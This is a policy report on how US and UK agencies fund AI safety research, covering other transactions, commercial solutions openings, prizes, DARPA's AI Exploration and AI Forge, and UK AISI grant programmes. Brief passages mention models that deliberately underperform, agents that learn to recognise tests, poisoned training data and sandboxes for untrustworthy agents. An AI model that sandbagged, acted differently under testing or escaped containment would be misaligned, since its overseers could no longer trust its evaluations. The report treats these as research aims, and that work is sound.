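A CSO would suit a company with an AI testing platform better than a university doing theoretical research. The unit asks for a firm's revenue or funds raised and its plan for selling the product, and it assesses "company viability" at the pitch. Nonprofit research institutions may take part in its prototype projects, but these criteria are a poor fit for a group that plans to publish its method and give it away.

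The defence department can also run CSOs under a separate law, 10 U.S.C. 3458. That law covered only "innovative" commercial products and services until December 2025, when Congress removed that word. The current text in PolicyRisk's *Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Products and Commercial Services* covers commercial products and services in general, chosen through an open call and expert review. The process counts as competitive. All agreements must have fixed prices, and a successful supplier can receive a follow-on production contract without another competition.

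This change matters for routine AI testing, which is usually a service and so does not qualify for a BAA. If a company already sells tests of AI models, a defence office can now buy them through a CSO without having to argue that they are new. CAISI cannot use this law, which applies only to the defence department and the military services.

### Can an AI test be a prototype?

The statute defines a prototype broadly, to include a proof of concept, a model, a process, a pilot of commercial technology and "agile development activity", meaning software built in short cycles. DARPA's training adds that a prototype can be virtual. A tool for testing AI is therefore not excluded just because it is software.

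The requirement for a defence purpose is harder to meet. A prototype project must be directly relevant to making defence personnel more effective, or to improving systems that the department uses, is developing or proposes to acquire. DARPA interprets proposed acquisitions broadly and does not require an approved budget or a formal plan to buy anything. A general aim of making AI safer would still not be enough.

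Three examples show where the line probably falls:

- *An evaluation method.* A procedure for checking whether a coding agent has sabotaged military software is a process with a clear defence use. A general statistical theory of test scores fits better under a research OT or a grant.
- *A benchmark.* A first set of tasks that shows whether AI assistants can handle military logistics could be a proof of concept. Running the finished set on every new model is no longer prototyping.
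- *An interpretability tool.* Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A tool that warns an analyst when a model's reasoning is unreliable could qualify if the team tries it on a system the department uses. An open-ended study of how models represent concepts would be much harder to defend.

DARPA's practice supports a broad reading of "prototype". All awards in its AI Exploration programme are prototype OTs, although they begin with a feasibility study. So an evaluation method, benchmark or interpretability tool can count as a prototype if the project ends with a demonstration and has a defence use. An agency that stretched the definition to cover pure theory would expose itself to a protest that it had misused its OT authority, which is the only kind of OT protest GAO can still hear.

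The prototype route also suits benchmarks because the law defines follow-on production to include work that would "sustain, or otherwise implement" a successful prototype. A team that won its first award competitively and built a good set of tests could therefore get a second agreement to keep running them, without competing again. For defence uses, this offers a way to move from research to routine testing. It could also lock the department into one team's view of what to test, so the follow-on agreement should be short.

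OTs also make it easier to change a project's direction. DARPA notes that, because the Competition in Contracting Act doesn't apply, an agency can add phases to a project without the usual disputes about its original scope. The Defense Innovation Unit's agreements let the parties change the work if both agree. If a developer replaced the model under study halfway through a project, the researchers could switch to the new one without another competition.

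### Which civilian agencies can use OTs

DARPA counts 15 civilian agencies with their own authority to sign OTs. Their powers differ, and some cover only particular programmes or have expiry dates.

| Agency | Authority | Use for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | General authority under the Space Act of 1958 | Only for work connected to NASA's mission |
| Department of Energy | General authority in 42 U.S.C. 7256 | Possible for research within the department's mission |
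| Department of Homeland Security | A pilot that borrows the defence prototype statute | Possible for security tools while the authority lasts |
| National Science Foundation | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for its technology directorate | Possible for applied research and new technology |
| NIST | Commerce Department authority for semiconductor programmes | Doubtful for general AI testing |

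These powers can be temporary. One codified version of the Department of Homeland Security's pilot, in the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects*, was due to expire on 30 September 2024. An agency that depends on repeated extensions will find it hard to plan a standing fund.

The Commerce Department can sign OTs under the semiconductor law, and NIST helps to run the semiconductor programmes, but CAISI, NIST's AI centre, may not be able to use the same power to pay for tests of chatbots. It would probably need clearer authority from Congress. Until then it could advise a defence agency that signed the OTs, but the prototypes would have to serve a defence purpose.

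The Department of Energy offers the most detailed recent example of a civilian OT for AI. Its Genesis Mission uses AI and the department's supercomputers to speed up scientific research, and on 2 July 2026 the department posted *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). A safety programme could reuse these agreements, although the Genesis Mission itself does not fund AI safety. Its stated aims include developing "self-improving AI models" and doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

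The department offers eight combinations of preset terms. A recipient gets either milestone payments or reimbursement of its costs, one of two sets of patent terms, and one of two sets of data terms. The two sides still have to negotiate the project's milestones or technical objectives. The research partners also have to agree on how to share data and intellectual property, and a team that works with a national laboratory may need further agreements. Any of these could become the slowest step.

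Once work begins, the milestone agreement sets a fairly quick pace:

- After the recipient delivers a milestone, the department has ten business days to accept or reject it.
- After acceptance, the recipient can request payment, and the department pays within 30 calendar days.
- After six months, the department reviews the project and decides whether it should continue.

Even if the recipient requests payment on the day of acceptance, the money may not arrive until about 44 days after delivery. Until then, the recipient must cover the cost of the work on the milestone. A university can usually do this, but a new nonprofit might need a bank loan or a donor, so it may be able to take part only if reimbursement is an option.

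The sample agreement also shows that an OT can still contain many rules. It bars foreign organisations and requires all work to take place in the United States, unless the department grants a waiver. It provides for security reviews after selection and during the project, with no right of appeal. An agency that copied these terms for AI safety research could not easily fund a British group.

### The 2025 and 2026 procurement orders

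The Trump administration has encouraged defence agencies to use OTs more often. On 6 March 2025, the defence secretary made OTs and CSOs the default for software programmes on the department's fast software track, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. Executive Order 14265, issued on 9 April, directed the department to prefer OTs and other flexible methods. It also gave the secretary 60 days to send the president a plan for reforming defence purchasing, part of which appears in Prince, Garland and Turner's slides, *Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Agreements* (2025). The preference does not apply to NIST or any other civilian agency.

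A second order, Executive Order 14402 of 30 April 2026, makes fixed-price contracts the default across the whole executive branch (*Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, Federal Register, 2026). A contracting officer who wants to reimburse a contractor's costs instead must justify the choice in writing. The agency's head must also approve that choice for contracts above $100 million at the defence department, or $10 million at most civilian agencies.

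The order exempts research contracts only from needing approval by the agency's head. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), the official guidance issued in June 2026, exempts research and development contracts from the new justification requirement altogether, though contracting officers must still record why they chose a contract type. The order concerns contract types under the FAR, so it does not directly govern OTs or grants.

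CAISI could therefore still reimburse the costs of a research contract without the new justification. A large contract for routine testing would not qualify for the research exemption, but for an agency like NIST the guidance applies only to contracts of $10 million or more, which is CAISI's entire annual budget.

### What fixed payments mean for uncertain research

Fixed prices work well when a supplier knows what a job will cost, but researchers often don't. Suppose a new evaluation has a 70% chance of costing $400,000 and a 30% chance of costing $900,000 because the first approach fails. The expected cost is $550,000 (0.7 × $400,000 + 0.3 × $900,000). If the agency reimburses costs, it pays about that much on average. If it offers a fixed $550,000, the team has a 30% chance of losing $350,000.

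A large company with many such projects can absorb the loss, because savings on some projects offset overruns on others. With 20 independent projects, the standard deviation of its total cost would be about 9% of the total price, compared with 42% for a team with one project. The small team may have to ask for much more money, promise something easier, or stop when the money runs out. Fixed prices can therefore favour established firms even when the application rules do not.

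The wording of milestones can solve much of this problem. A milestone such as "find a method that detects 95% of hidden sabotage" puts the scientific risk on the team. If the milestone is instead "test three methods on five models and report the results", the team can price a fixed piece of work and is paid the same even if all three methods fail. Paying for completed tests is also better for evaluation research, because a team that is paid only when it finds a flaw has a reason to exaggerate one.

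An agency can also pay a fixed sum for an agreed amount of effort. The FAR has such a contract for work that the parties can describe only in general terms, which is more like hiring a research team for a year than buying a product. The 2026 guidance groups these contracts with cost-reimbursement contracts, but the research exemption applies to them too. OTs allow other combinations of payment terms. In its microelectronics programme, DARPA pays 90% of costs each month and withholds 10% until the recipient completes key milestones, so the recipient does not have to finance most of the work itself.

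### Prize competitions

In a prize competition, the agency pays only for results. It chooses a problem and a way to score solutions, then publishes the rules, the deadline and the prize amount. Entrants register and do the work at their own expense. Judges score the entries, and the agency checks that the winners are eligible and pays them.

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave federal agencies a general power to run prize competitions, so NIST doesn't need OT authority to hold one. The agency's head must approve cash prizes totalling more than $1 million. The law generally limits cash prizes to US citizens, permanent residents and organisations based in the country. The defence department has its own prize law, section 4025 of title 10 in the U.S. Code (2021).

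Prizes can help newcomers because the judges can score a result without knowing who produced it. The agency also doesn't have to negotiate a budget with each entrant. But it has to design the scoring before anyone starts, and that may be the hardest part of AI evaluation. In a contest to detect models that deliberately underperform, for instance, the agency would need a hidden set of models whose true abilities it already knew. If those models were too artificial, the winning method might fail on real ones.

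Prize money also arrives at the end, and most entrants get none. If 20 equally capable teams compete for a single $500,000 prize, each can expect to win $25,000 on average, so a team that would have to spend $60,000 on its entry has no financial reason to take part. Such a team would enter only if there were eight teams or fewer, or if it valued the publicity or wanted to do the research anyway. An agency can improve teams' odds of being paid by giving money to several finalists partway through, but this requires another round of judging.

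A prize therefore works best for a problem with a clear score and modest costs, such as finding errors in an existing benchmark. It is a bad way to pay for expensive human comparison data, because every serious entrant would have to buy its own.

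## US programmes that fund AI safety research on short schedules

DARPA has tried two ways to fund AI research quickly. Under AI Exploration, which began in 2018, it paid for small projects through prototype other transactions (OTs) and aimed to sign each agreement within 90 days of a call. AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and CAISI, opened in June 2026 and funds university research on making AI systems understandable, controllable and secure. This work is much closer to AI safety than AI Exploration's was, though AI Exploration had a faster planned schedule.

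### AI Exploration's 90-day clock

DARPA promised in its launch statement, *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), that projects would start within three months of each call. It borrowed the method from Disruptioneering, a fast-track scheme that one of its offices already used for other technologies.

DARPA issued its short calls under a standing announcement that stayed open for about a year. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019) set this schedule:

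| Stage | Timing |
|---|---|
| DARPA posts a call | Day 0 |
| Full proposals are due | Day 30 or later |
| Target for signing agreements | By day 90 |
| Phase 1, a feasibility study | About 3 to 9 months |
| Phase 2, a proof of concept | About 9 to 15 months |

DARPA expected the two phases to take no more than 18 months in total and capped the combined award at $1 million. On this schedule, a team would finish even a nine-month feasibility study about a year after the call. The plan for the 2026 MURI competition allowed 423 days between the call and the start of grants, so its university teams would still have been waiting to start at that point.

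Part of the saving came from using OTs, which let DARPA give applicants 30 days instead of 45. DARPA probably saved more by settling the terms in advance. Every applicant had to read a model agreement before applying. Applicants could suggest changes, but DARPA took silence as acceptance in principle. Each agreement paid fixed sums for completed milestones, so the two sides did not have to negotiate which costs the government would reimburse.

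DARPA also skipped the white-paper stage and aimed to review proposals as soon as possible after they arrived. Reviewers judged each proposal separately, first on technical merit, then on relevance to DARPA's mission, and then on price. They could not select a proposal whose weaknesses would take extensive negotiation to fix, so they might have passed over a promising idea and funded a weaker one that needed less negotiation.

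This speed placed some burden on applicants, who all had to write a full three-volume proposal, possibly within 30 days. DARPA warned that some of the necessary registrations could take up to a month, so an organisation that had never worked with the government might need the whole period to register.

The rules also let DARPA end negotiations if the two sides had not signed by day 90. This gave a university's lawyers a reason to hurry, but it made the programme's speed harder to judge. If DARPA selected ten teams, signed seven agreements by day 90 and dropped the other three, every award would have met the target even though three selected teams got nothing. A better measure would be the share of selected teams that signed on time.

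DARPA could pay for Phase 2 without holding another competition. It asked applicants to keep their offers open for 365 days, which was just long enough for a team that applied on day 30, signed on day 90 and spent nine months on the Phase 1 feasibility study. This is a sensible way to fund uncertain ideas because the agency can stop after Phase 1, having spent only part of the money.

The $1 million cap included any contribution required from the team. A team that owed the one-third cost share could get at most about $667,000 from the government, although universities and nonprofits could usually avoid the share under the OT rules. By the earlier estimate, human comparison data for one set of 32-hour tasks would use up the whole award. AI Exploration could have paid for a new evaluation method or a pilot, but hardly for a large benchmark of long tasks.

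Safety was also not the programme's main subject. AI Exploration funded "third wave" AI, DARPA's name for systems that adapt to changing situations, unlike the rule-based systems of the first wave and the statistical learning of the second. Research on robustness or assurance could fit, since DARPA wanted to overcome the weaknesses of earlier systems, but DARPA could disregard any proposal that didn't answer an open call. A routine test of a commercial language model would have been hard to fit, because every project had to offer insights into third-wave technology.

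DARPA wrote that the programme would take the agency "from idea inception to exploration in fewer than 90 days". The 90 days did not include the time DARPA's staff spent choosing the topic and writing the call. They also did not include the time an outside researcher spent waiting for a call on the right subject, which might never come.

### A target without a published record

DARPA was still using the format seven years after the launch. HigherGov's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* lists an edition that opened on 5 December 2024 and closed on 4 December 2025, with the same phases and $1 million cap. DARPA evidently found the format workable, but its continued use is much weaker evidence that the agency met the 90-day target, because the announcements describe only what the agency intended to do.

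Each call had to include a deadline for signing, so anyone with the dates of the agreements should be able to check whether they were signed on time. But this check would miss the negotiations that DARPA abandoned, because those produced no agreement.

DARPA does not seem to have directly replaced the announcement that closed in December 2025. Researchers can instead apply through its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), which opened on 28 August 2026 and accepts short summaries, abstracts and full proposals on a rolling basis for a year. They therefore do not have to wait for a call on the right topic. However, a lead researcher can have only one submission under review at a time, so a slow answer on one idea delays the next.

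### What AI Forge funds

AI Forge began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants helped draw up 15 research challenges. In its launch statement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised to revisit the list every six months.

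The challenge report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains five challenges in each area:

- *Interpretability* includes a challenge to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internal workings.
- *AI control* research develops ways to keep a system within the limits its users set. One challenge is to build secure "sandboxes", or closed environments that contain an AI agent even if it is untrustworthy. Checking every action in advance could be too slow, so DARPA suggests doing this only for the riskiest ones.
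- *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. One challenge is to limit the damage from poisoned training data even if nobody can find the poisoned files.

Three of the 15 challenges are directly about evaluation. One is how to judge scientific work done by AI systems that know more than human experts, and another is how to make robustness benchmarks reliable enough for officials to base decisions on them. The third, predicting how an agent will perform in real use, may be the most useful to CAISI. DARPA argues that today's fixed benchmarks predict this poorly and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test. It wants researchers to disrupt the agent's surroundings while it works, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures instead of only measuring average performance.

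According to DARPA, companies neglect these problems because solving them would not pay off quickly. This explanation is convincing for some of the problems, such as stopping an agent from leaking information between classification levels, but less so for defending agents against attackers, because the companies' ordinary customers want that too.

The companies' role also needs watching. DARPA tells them on its programme page that AI Forge is a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Developers know their own systems best and can supply models and computing power that universities lack. But if the research leads to tests that these companies must later pass, they will have had a say in what the tests measure.

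### From a request for information to an award

DARPA started by asking universities what they could do. Its *Request for Information* (2026) was open from 1 to 22 June and allowed each university one response of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior official. Researchers probably had less than three weeks to contribute, because universities needed time to combine their material. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, the research office asked people across the campus for material to include in a single response.

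DARPA asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. Universities that had not done so had to explain what usually delayed them. Any fast fund could ask the same questions to identify slow legal offices before making an award.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses. By late August, 129 institutions had joined the programme's forum, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the forum's online platform. A team goes through these steps to win an award:

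1. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that manages the competition, sends the call to the forum's members.
2. The university submits a five-page abstract that addresses one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses some teams to present at a Pitch Day, in person or online.
4. After the presentations, the council selects the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
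6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

The five-page limit covers only the abstract. The team must also send a letter of endorsement from the university, CVs, an estimate of resources, a list of existing intellectual property and a form about foreign participants. This is still much less work than an AI Exploration proposal, and the council can reject weak ideas before anyone prepares a full budget.

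GovSignals does not list the council's members, so it is unclear whether company staff will vote on proposals. They may see some of the material, because DARPA said in its request for information that it would share universities' responses with experts from frontier AI companies once those companies had joined the forum.

The timeline so far is as follows:

| Date | Event | Days after the request opened |
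|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | |
| January 2026 | Companies and agencies meet at the workshop | |
| 1 June 2026 | DARPA publishes the challenges and the request for information | 0 |
| 22 June 2026 | Universities' responses are due | 21 |
| 24 August 2026 | First-cycle abstracts are due | 84 |
| 23 October 2026 | The forum is due to publish its next schedule | 144 |
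| 25 November 2026 | The forum's portal still mentions no awards | 177 |

The August deadline comes from a grant-search site, Granted AI's *AI Forge*, and is the least certain date in the table. It fits with GovSignals' page, which showed no open challenges two days later.

It is unclear whether DARPA has made the first awards. The forum's portal, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, mentioned none on 25 November, but it still listed a schedule as due on 23 October, so the page was probably out of date. Riverside Research could have signed subcontracts without announcing them.

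If it had not, the first applicants had already waited 93 days since the abstract deadline. AI Forge would then have missed AI Exploration's 90-day target whenever its call appeared, because that target ran from the call, which came before the deadline.

But most of the delay came earlier. More than ten months passed between the AI Action Plan and the request for information, and nearly three more before abstracts were due. Even on the slowest of METR's estimates, the time horizon of AI models nearly tripled between the January workshop and late November. Later cycles should go faster because DARPA won't have to set up the forum, recruit the universities and write the forms again. It expects to issue a new call about every six months, so a researcher with a new idea would wait an average of three months for the next one.

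### The money and who can apply

In June, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The cap for the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overheads. Applicants budgeted for cloud computing separately, so a team that needed to run many experiments on large models could still spend most of the award on people.

A defence department statement about a new agreement with NSF, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer in October 2026, put AI Forge at $40 million but did not say over how many years. That would pay for at most 26 projects at the first-cycle cap, and fewer after administrative costs. It is also four times CAISI's reported annual budget, so AI Forge could greatly increase the outside research available to the center.

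The eligibility rules are much narrower than AI Exploration's, which let almost any capable organisation apply and admitted foreign ones that met security and export rules. In AI Forge:

- Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot take part at all.
- Each university can submit one abstract per cycle.
- The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. The citizenship rule also applies to co-leads.
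- Companies, consultants and other universities can join as partners if Riverside Research approves them.
- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

These rules exclude some of the organisations with the most relevant experience. METR, for example, could take part only as a university's partner. DARPA presumably limited the competition to universities because it wanted to build up academic research and needed partners with similar contracts. An evaluation fund would have less reason to limit applications to universities, since much of the expertise is in small nonprofits.

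The limit of one abstract per university keeps the council's workload small, since the institutions in the forum in August could submit at most 129 in total. But it also means that universities do part of the selection. A university with twenty suitable research groups gets the same single chance as a university with one, and the administrators who choose between the groups may know little about AI safety. Researchers whose university doesn't select them can join other universities' teams as co-leads, which reduces the harm.

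The citizenship rules will affect many teams, because US computer science departments employ and train many foreign researchers. Someone on an H-1B work visa can be a project's technical lead but not its lead researcher or a co-lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also file a separate form and identity documents, and needs approval before taking part in the pitch. This adds a check to a process meant to be quick.

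The open-source requirement helps other researchers find mistakes, but if a team publishes all of a benchmark's test questions, developers may deliberately or accidentally train new models on them. The scores will then overstate what the models can do. DARPA's report lists this contamination as a problem to solve. If the government agreed to an exception, a benchmark team could publish its method and a sample of tasks and keep the other tasks private.

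### Revising the challenges

By 25 November the forum's portal had a new list for the second cycle, with nine challenges instead of 15. The list added a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system. The evaluation of AI-generated science moved to this area from interpretability. A new challenge is about controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own. Robustness benchmarks no longer have their own challenge.

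Revising the challenges this often makes sense when METR's estimates imply that the time horizon of AI models doubles or triples in six months. But it may be hard on applicants, because a team that failed in the first cycle can apply again only if its idea fits the new list. Someone who spent the summer designing a robustness benchmark may have to present it as something else. DARPA could avoid this by accepting revised proposals on the old challenges for one more cycle.

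The two programmes save time in different places:

| | AI Exploration, 2019 rules | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | Full proposal | Five-page abstract |
| Selection | One review | Review of abstracts, then a pitch |
| Maximum award | $1 million, including any cost share | $1.5 million, with cloud computing separate |
| Project length | Up to 18 months | 12 months |
| Published target for signing | 90 days after the call | None on the programme's public pages |

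A fast fund for AI safety could combine AI Forge's short abstract and pitch with AI Exploration's model agreement and signing date. The second selection round would make it harder to finish within 90 days, but the fund could still do so by allowing, for example, 20 days for abstracts, 15 for review, 20 to prepare and judge the pitches, and 35 to negotiate and sign.

### CLARA

DARPA launched a more theoretical programme in February 2026. CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software reaches conclusions through explicit logical steps. DARPA hopes that people could then check a proof of the system's answer. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA thinks developers get only weak assurance from their current practice of attaching reasoning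 tools to language models.

Daigle does not specify the type of agreement or an award schedule, so CLARA adds little to the evidence on speed. Speed also matters less for theoretical work like this.

### Why these cases cannot settle whether speed helps

AI Exploration has run for a long time, so an agency can probably keep issuing short calls on preset terms. The response to AI Forge also suggests that fast calls would attract enough applicants, although an eight-page description of a university's strengths does not commit anyone to a project. Neither case shows that research funded quickly is as good as research funded slowly.

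If DARPA's AI Exploration projects did well, the cause could have been the topics or the teams rather than the programme's speed. DARPA picked the topics and may have favoured questions that a small team could explore in 18 months. Teams that can write a full proposal in 30 days may also be unusually well organised, or may have had the proposal half-written already.

DARPA could compare the two routes by listing 20 suitable topics and randomly assigning ten to 90-day calls and ten to an ordinary broad agency announcement (BAA). Outside experts would later judge the results without knowing which route each team had taken. With so few topics, they would detect only a large difference in quality. But DARPA would get a good estimate of the time saved and see how many selected teams dropped out because they could not sign by day 90.

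## UK government grants for AI safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models and gives grants to outside researchers. It opened three grant programmes between October 2024 and July 2025. The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, and the Challenge Fund covered AI security more broadly. The Alignment Project, by far the largest, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend.

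| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £4 million for the first phase | £5 million | Over £15 million at launch, later £27 million |
| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could lead | Staff of eligible UK organisations | Staff of universities and nonprofits worldwide | Researchers worldwide, including at companies |
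| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Closed | 26 November 2024 | 1 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Not published | 60 |

### The "fast" grants of 2024

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, first advertised the systemic programme as "fast grants" and said it expected to make about 20 exploratory awards (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). It had dropped "fast" from the name by the time applications opened five months later. The later dates below come from its official listing for applicants, *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024).

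| Step | Date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 May 2024 | 0 |
| Applications open | 15 October 2024 | 146 |
| Applications close | 26 November 2024 | 188 |
| Shortlist due | Mid-December 2024 | About 207 |
| Detailed budgets due | 9 January 2025 | 232 |
| Final decision due | Mid-January 2025 | About 238 |
| Grants due to start | 5 February 2025 | 259 |

The plan was fast once applications opened. Grants were to start 113 days after opening and 71 days after the deadline, compared with 423 and 238 days in the MURI competition. But more than half of the 259 days passed before anyone could apply.

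UK AISI may have slightly missed the planned start date of 5 February 2025. Its announcement of the winners, *Strengthening AI resilience*, is undated but uses the name AI Security Institute, which it adopted on 14 February. The institute probably did not add the new name later, because it left the old name in an earlier article, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, and added a note about the change. The projects could still have started before the institute published the list of winners. They were under way by early June, when its *Grants* page advertised a webinar for the Challenge Fund.

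Two branches of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, ran the review process. More than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and UK AISI chose the final 20. If three people read each application, each reviewer had about six to read in about 19 days, which seems manageable. External review can therefore be quick if the funder recruits enough reviewers before the deadline.

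Applicants first sent only a rough budget, so more than 200 unsuccessful teams didn't have to prepare a detailed one. The shortlisted teams had less than four weeks, over Christmas, to write their detailed budgets.

UK AISI also considered using a lottery for part of the shortlist, according to the applicant Q&A in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). It is unclear whether it used one. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between applications that reviewers can't rank. It would also have let the institute compare teams that reached the panel with similar teams that missed out by chance.

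The programme needed speed less than its original name suggests, because UK AISI wanted research on risks two to five years away. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the whole fund at £8.5 million. UK AISI planned to use the first projects to choose topics for larger grants, but in June 2025 its grants page still gave no date for a second phase.

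### The Challenge Fund's changing timetable

The Challenge Fund accepted applications for 149 days and measured its response times from the day each team applied, so it was the closest of the three to a rolling solicitation. Official documents gave three different timetables:

- At the launch, the government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks (the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*).
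- The listing for applicants, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for a decision on the full application. Teams would revise their proposals in between, for a period to be agreed case by case.
- UK AISI later cut this to two to four weeks for shortlisting, typically two for revision and up to four for the decision.

The longest expected wait fell from more than 24 weeks to about ten. Feedback from applicants may have contributed. In *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, published three months after the launch, the AI Security Institute acknowledged feedback about making the programme clearer and faster.

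UK AISI also changed its payment schedule. At first it planned to pay most teams only after they had finished the research and it had approved their final report. A small nonprofit with a £200,000 project might have had to cover the full amount itself until then. Under the new terms, UK AISI paid monthly in arrears. If the nonprofit spent the £200,000 evenly over six months, it would have to cover about £33,000 for each month it waited for payment.

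UK AISI does not seem to have published a list of winners, so outsiders cannot check whether it met any of its timetables. Twelve weeks after the launch was 28 May. The three-month update reported more than 100 applications but mentioned no awards. The official notice, which the AI Security Institute (2025) last edited on 27 October, doesn't mention any either, but it is weak evidence because parts of it are plainly careless. For example, it gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and end of the work, and it marks the fund as unsuitable for voluntary organisations although nonprofits could apply.

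In mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encouraged unsuccessful applicants to try the Alignment Project instead, in a set of answers to applicants titled *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Some applicants had probably received rejections by then.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project had one deadline and a tight plan, which appears in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025).

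| Step | Planned date | Days after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 30 July 2025 | 0 |
| Expressions of interest due | 10 September 2025 | 42 |
| Shortlist | 17 September 2025 | 49 |
| Full applications due | 15 October 2025 | 77 |
| Funding decisions | 5 to 19 November 2025 | 98 to 112 |

The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, day 205, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was 93 days after the last planned decision date. Some of the gap may have been for publicity, since ministers made the announcement at a summit in India and UK AISI may have told the winners earlier. The government may also have waited for new partners, whose contributions helped raise the total from £15 million to £27 million. If the winners did not hear until February, the decision took 163 days from the first deadline, more than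 twice as long as planned.

The selection process wasted much less of applicants' effort than the systemic grants had. The AI Security Institute invited 101 of more than 800 applicants to write full applications and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The table compares this with the other programmes that have published figures.

| | Passed the first stage | Won after passing it | Won overall |
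|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Alignment Project | 13% | 59% | 7.5% |
| MURI, fiscal year 2026 | 16% | 27% | 4% |

More than half of the teams that wrote a full application to the Alignment Project received funding, but UK AISI had already rejected seven in eight applicants on the basis of a short form. It had planned only a week to read the forms, presumably without knowing that more than 800 would arrive. If it kept to that schedule, reviewers may have spent only a few minutes on many good but unfamiliar ideas. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether the reviewers had misunderstood them.

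UK AISI gave winners a week to sign a standard agreement, which it did not normally negotiate, and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing. Applicants objected that this left no time to hire anyone, and the institute let them build recruitment into their schedules or, if necessary, start as late as March 2026.

Hiring delays are a bigger problem for short projects. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. A team that spent four months recruiting someone for a four-month project would take eight months to finish, however quickly UK AISI approved the grant. Very short grants therefore suit teams that already have staff.

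Researchers who missed the 2025 deadline face a much longer wait, probably nearly 16 months or more from that date, for another such call. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated the forecast. By August, the institute had changed its notice on *The Alignment Project* to say that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

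### How a testing institute works as a funder

The UK programmes differ from the American ones mainly in who runs them. CAISI helps DARPA with AI Forge but has no grant programme of its own, whereas UK AISI sets the research questions, chooses the grantees and has its own scientists work with them. UK AISI used grant agreements throughout. Its planned schedules were fast because it set short deadlines and fixed the terms in advance, neither of which required anything like OT authority.

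In the Alignment Project, a staff member called a research sponsor worked with each shortlisted team for three or four weeks to improve its methods, plan and budget. Sponsors also reviewed the expressions of interest, but they could not sit on the final panel because UK AISI worried that they would favour teams they had helped. This rule is sensible, but it applied only after sponsors had helped decide which seven in eight applicants to reject. A team that disagreed with the institute's general approach to alignment was most at risk at that earlier stage. The systemic programme's external reviewers gave such teams better protection.

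Sponsors' help also takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 101 shortlisted teams needed just five hours from a sponsor, the institute's staff put about 500 hours into proposals and then rejected about 40% of them. UK AISI can do this because it has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has a much smaller budget and would probably have to help fewer teams or ask outside experts to help them.

Grantees can receive several kinds of support besides cash:

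- *Computing power.* Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in credits, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research organisation through which Canada's AI Safety Institute joined the project. Divided equally among the 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each.
- *Expert advice.* Research sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the teams after the award.
- *Investment.* Private funders can invest in companies in return for shares. This gives companies another route to funding, since UK subsidy rules can exclude commercial applicants that have received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three years.

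The eligibility rules were generous too. The project accepted applicants of any nationality, and UK AISI offered to find host organisations for independent researchers. The systemic grants required a UK lead, but up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad. UKRI did not limit the number of applications from each university, so universities did not have to choose a single team.

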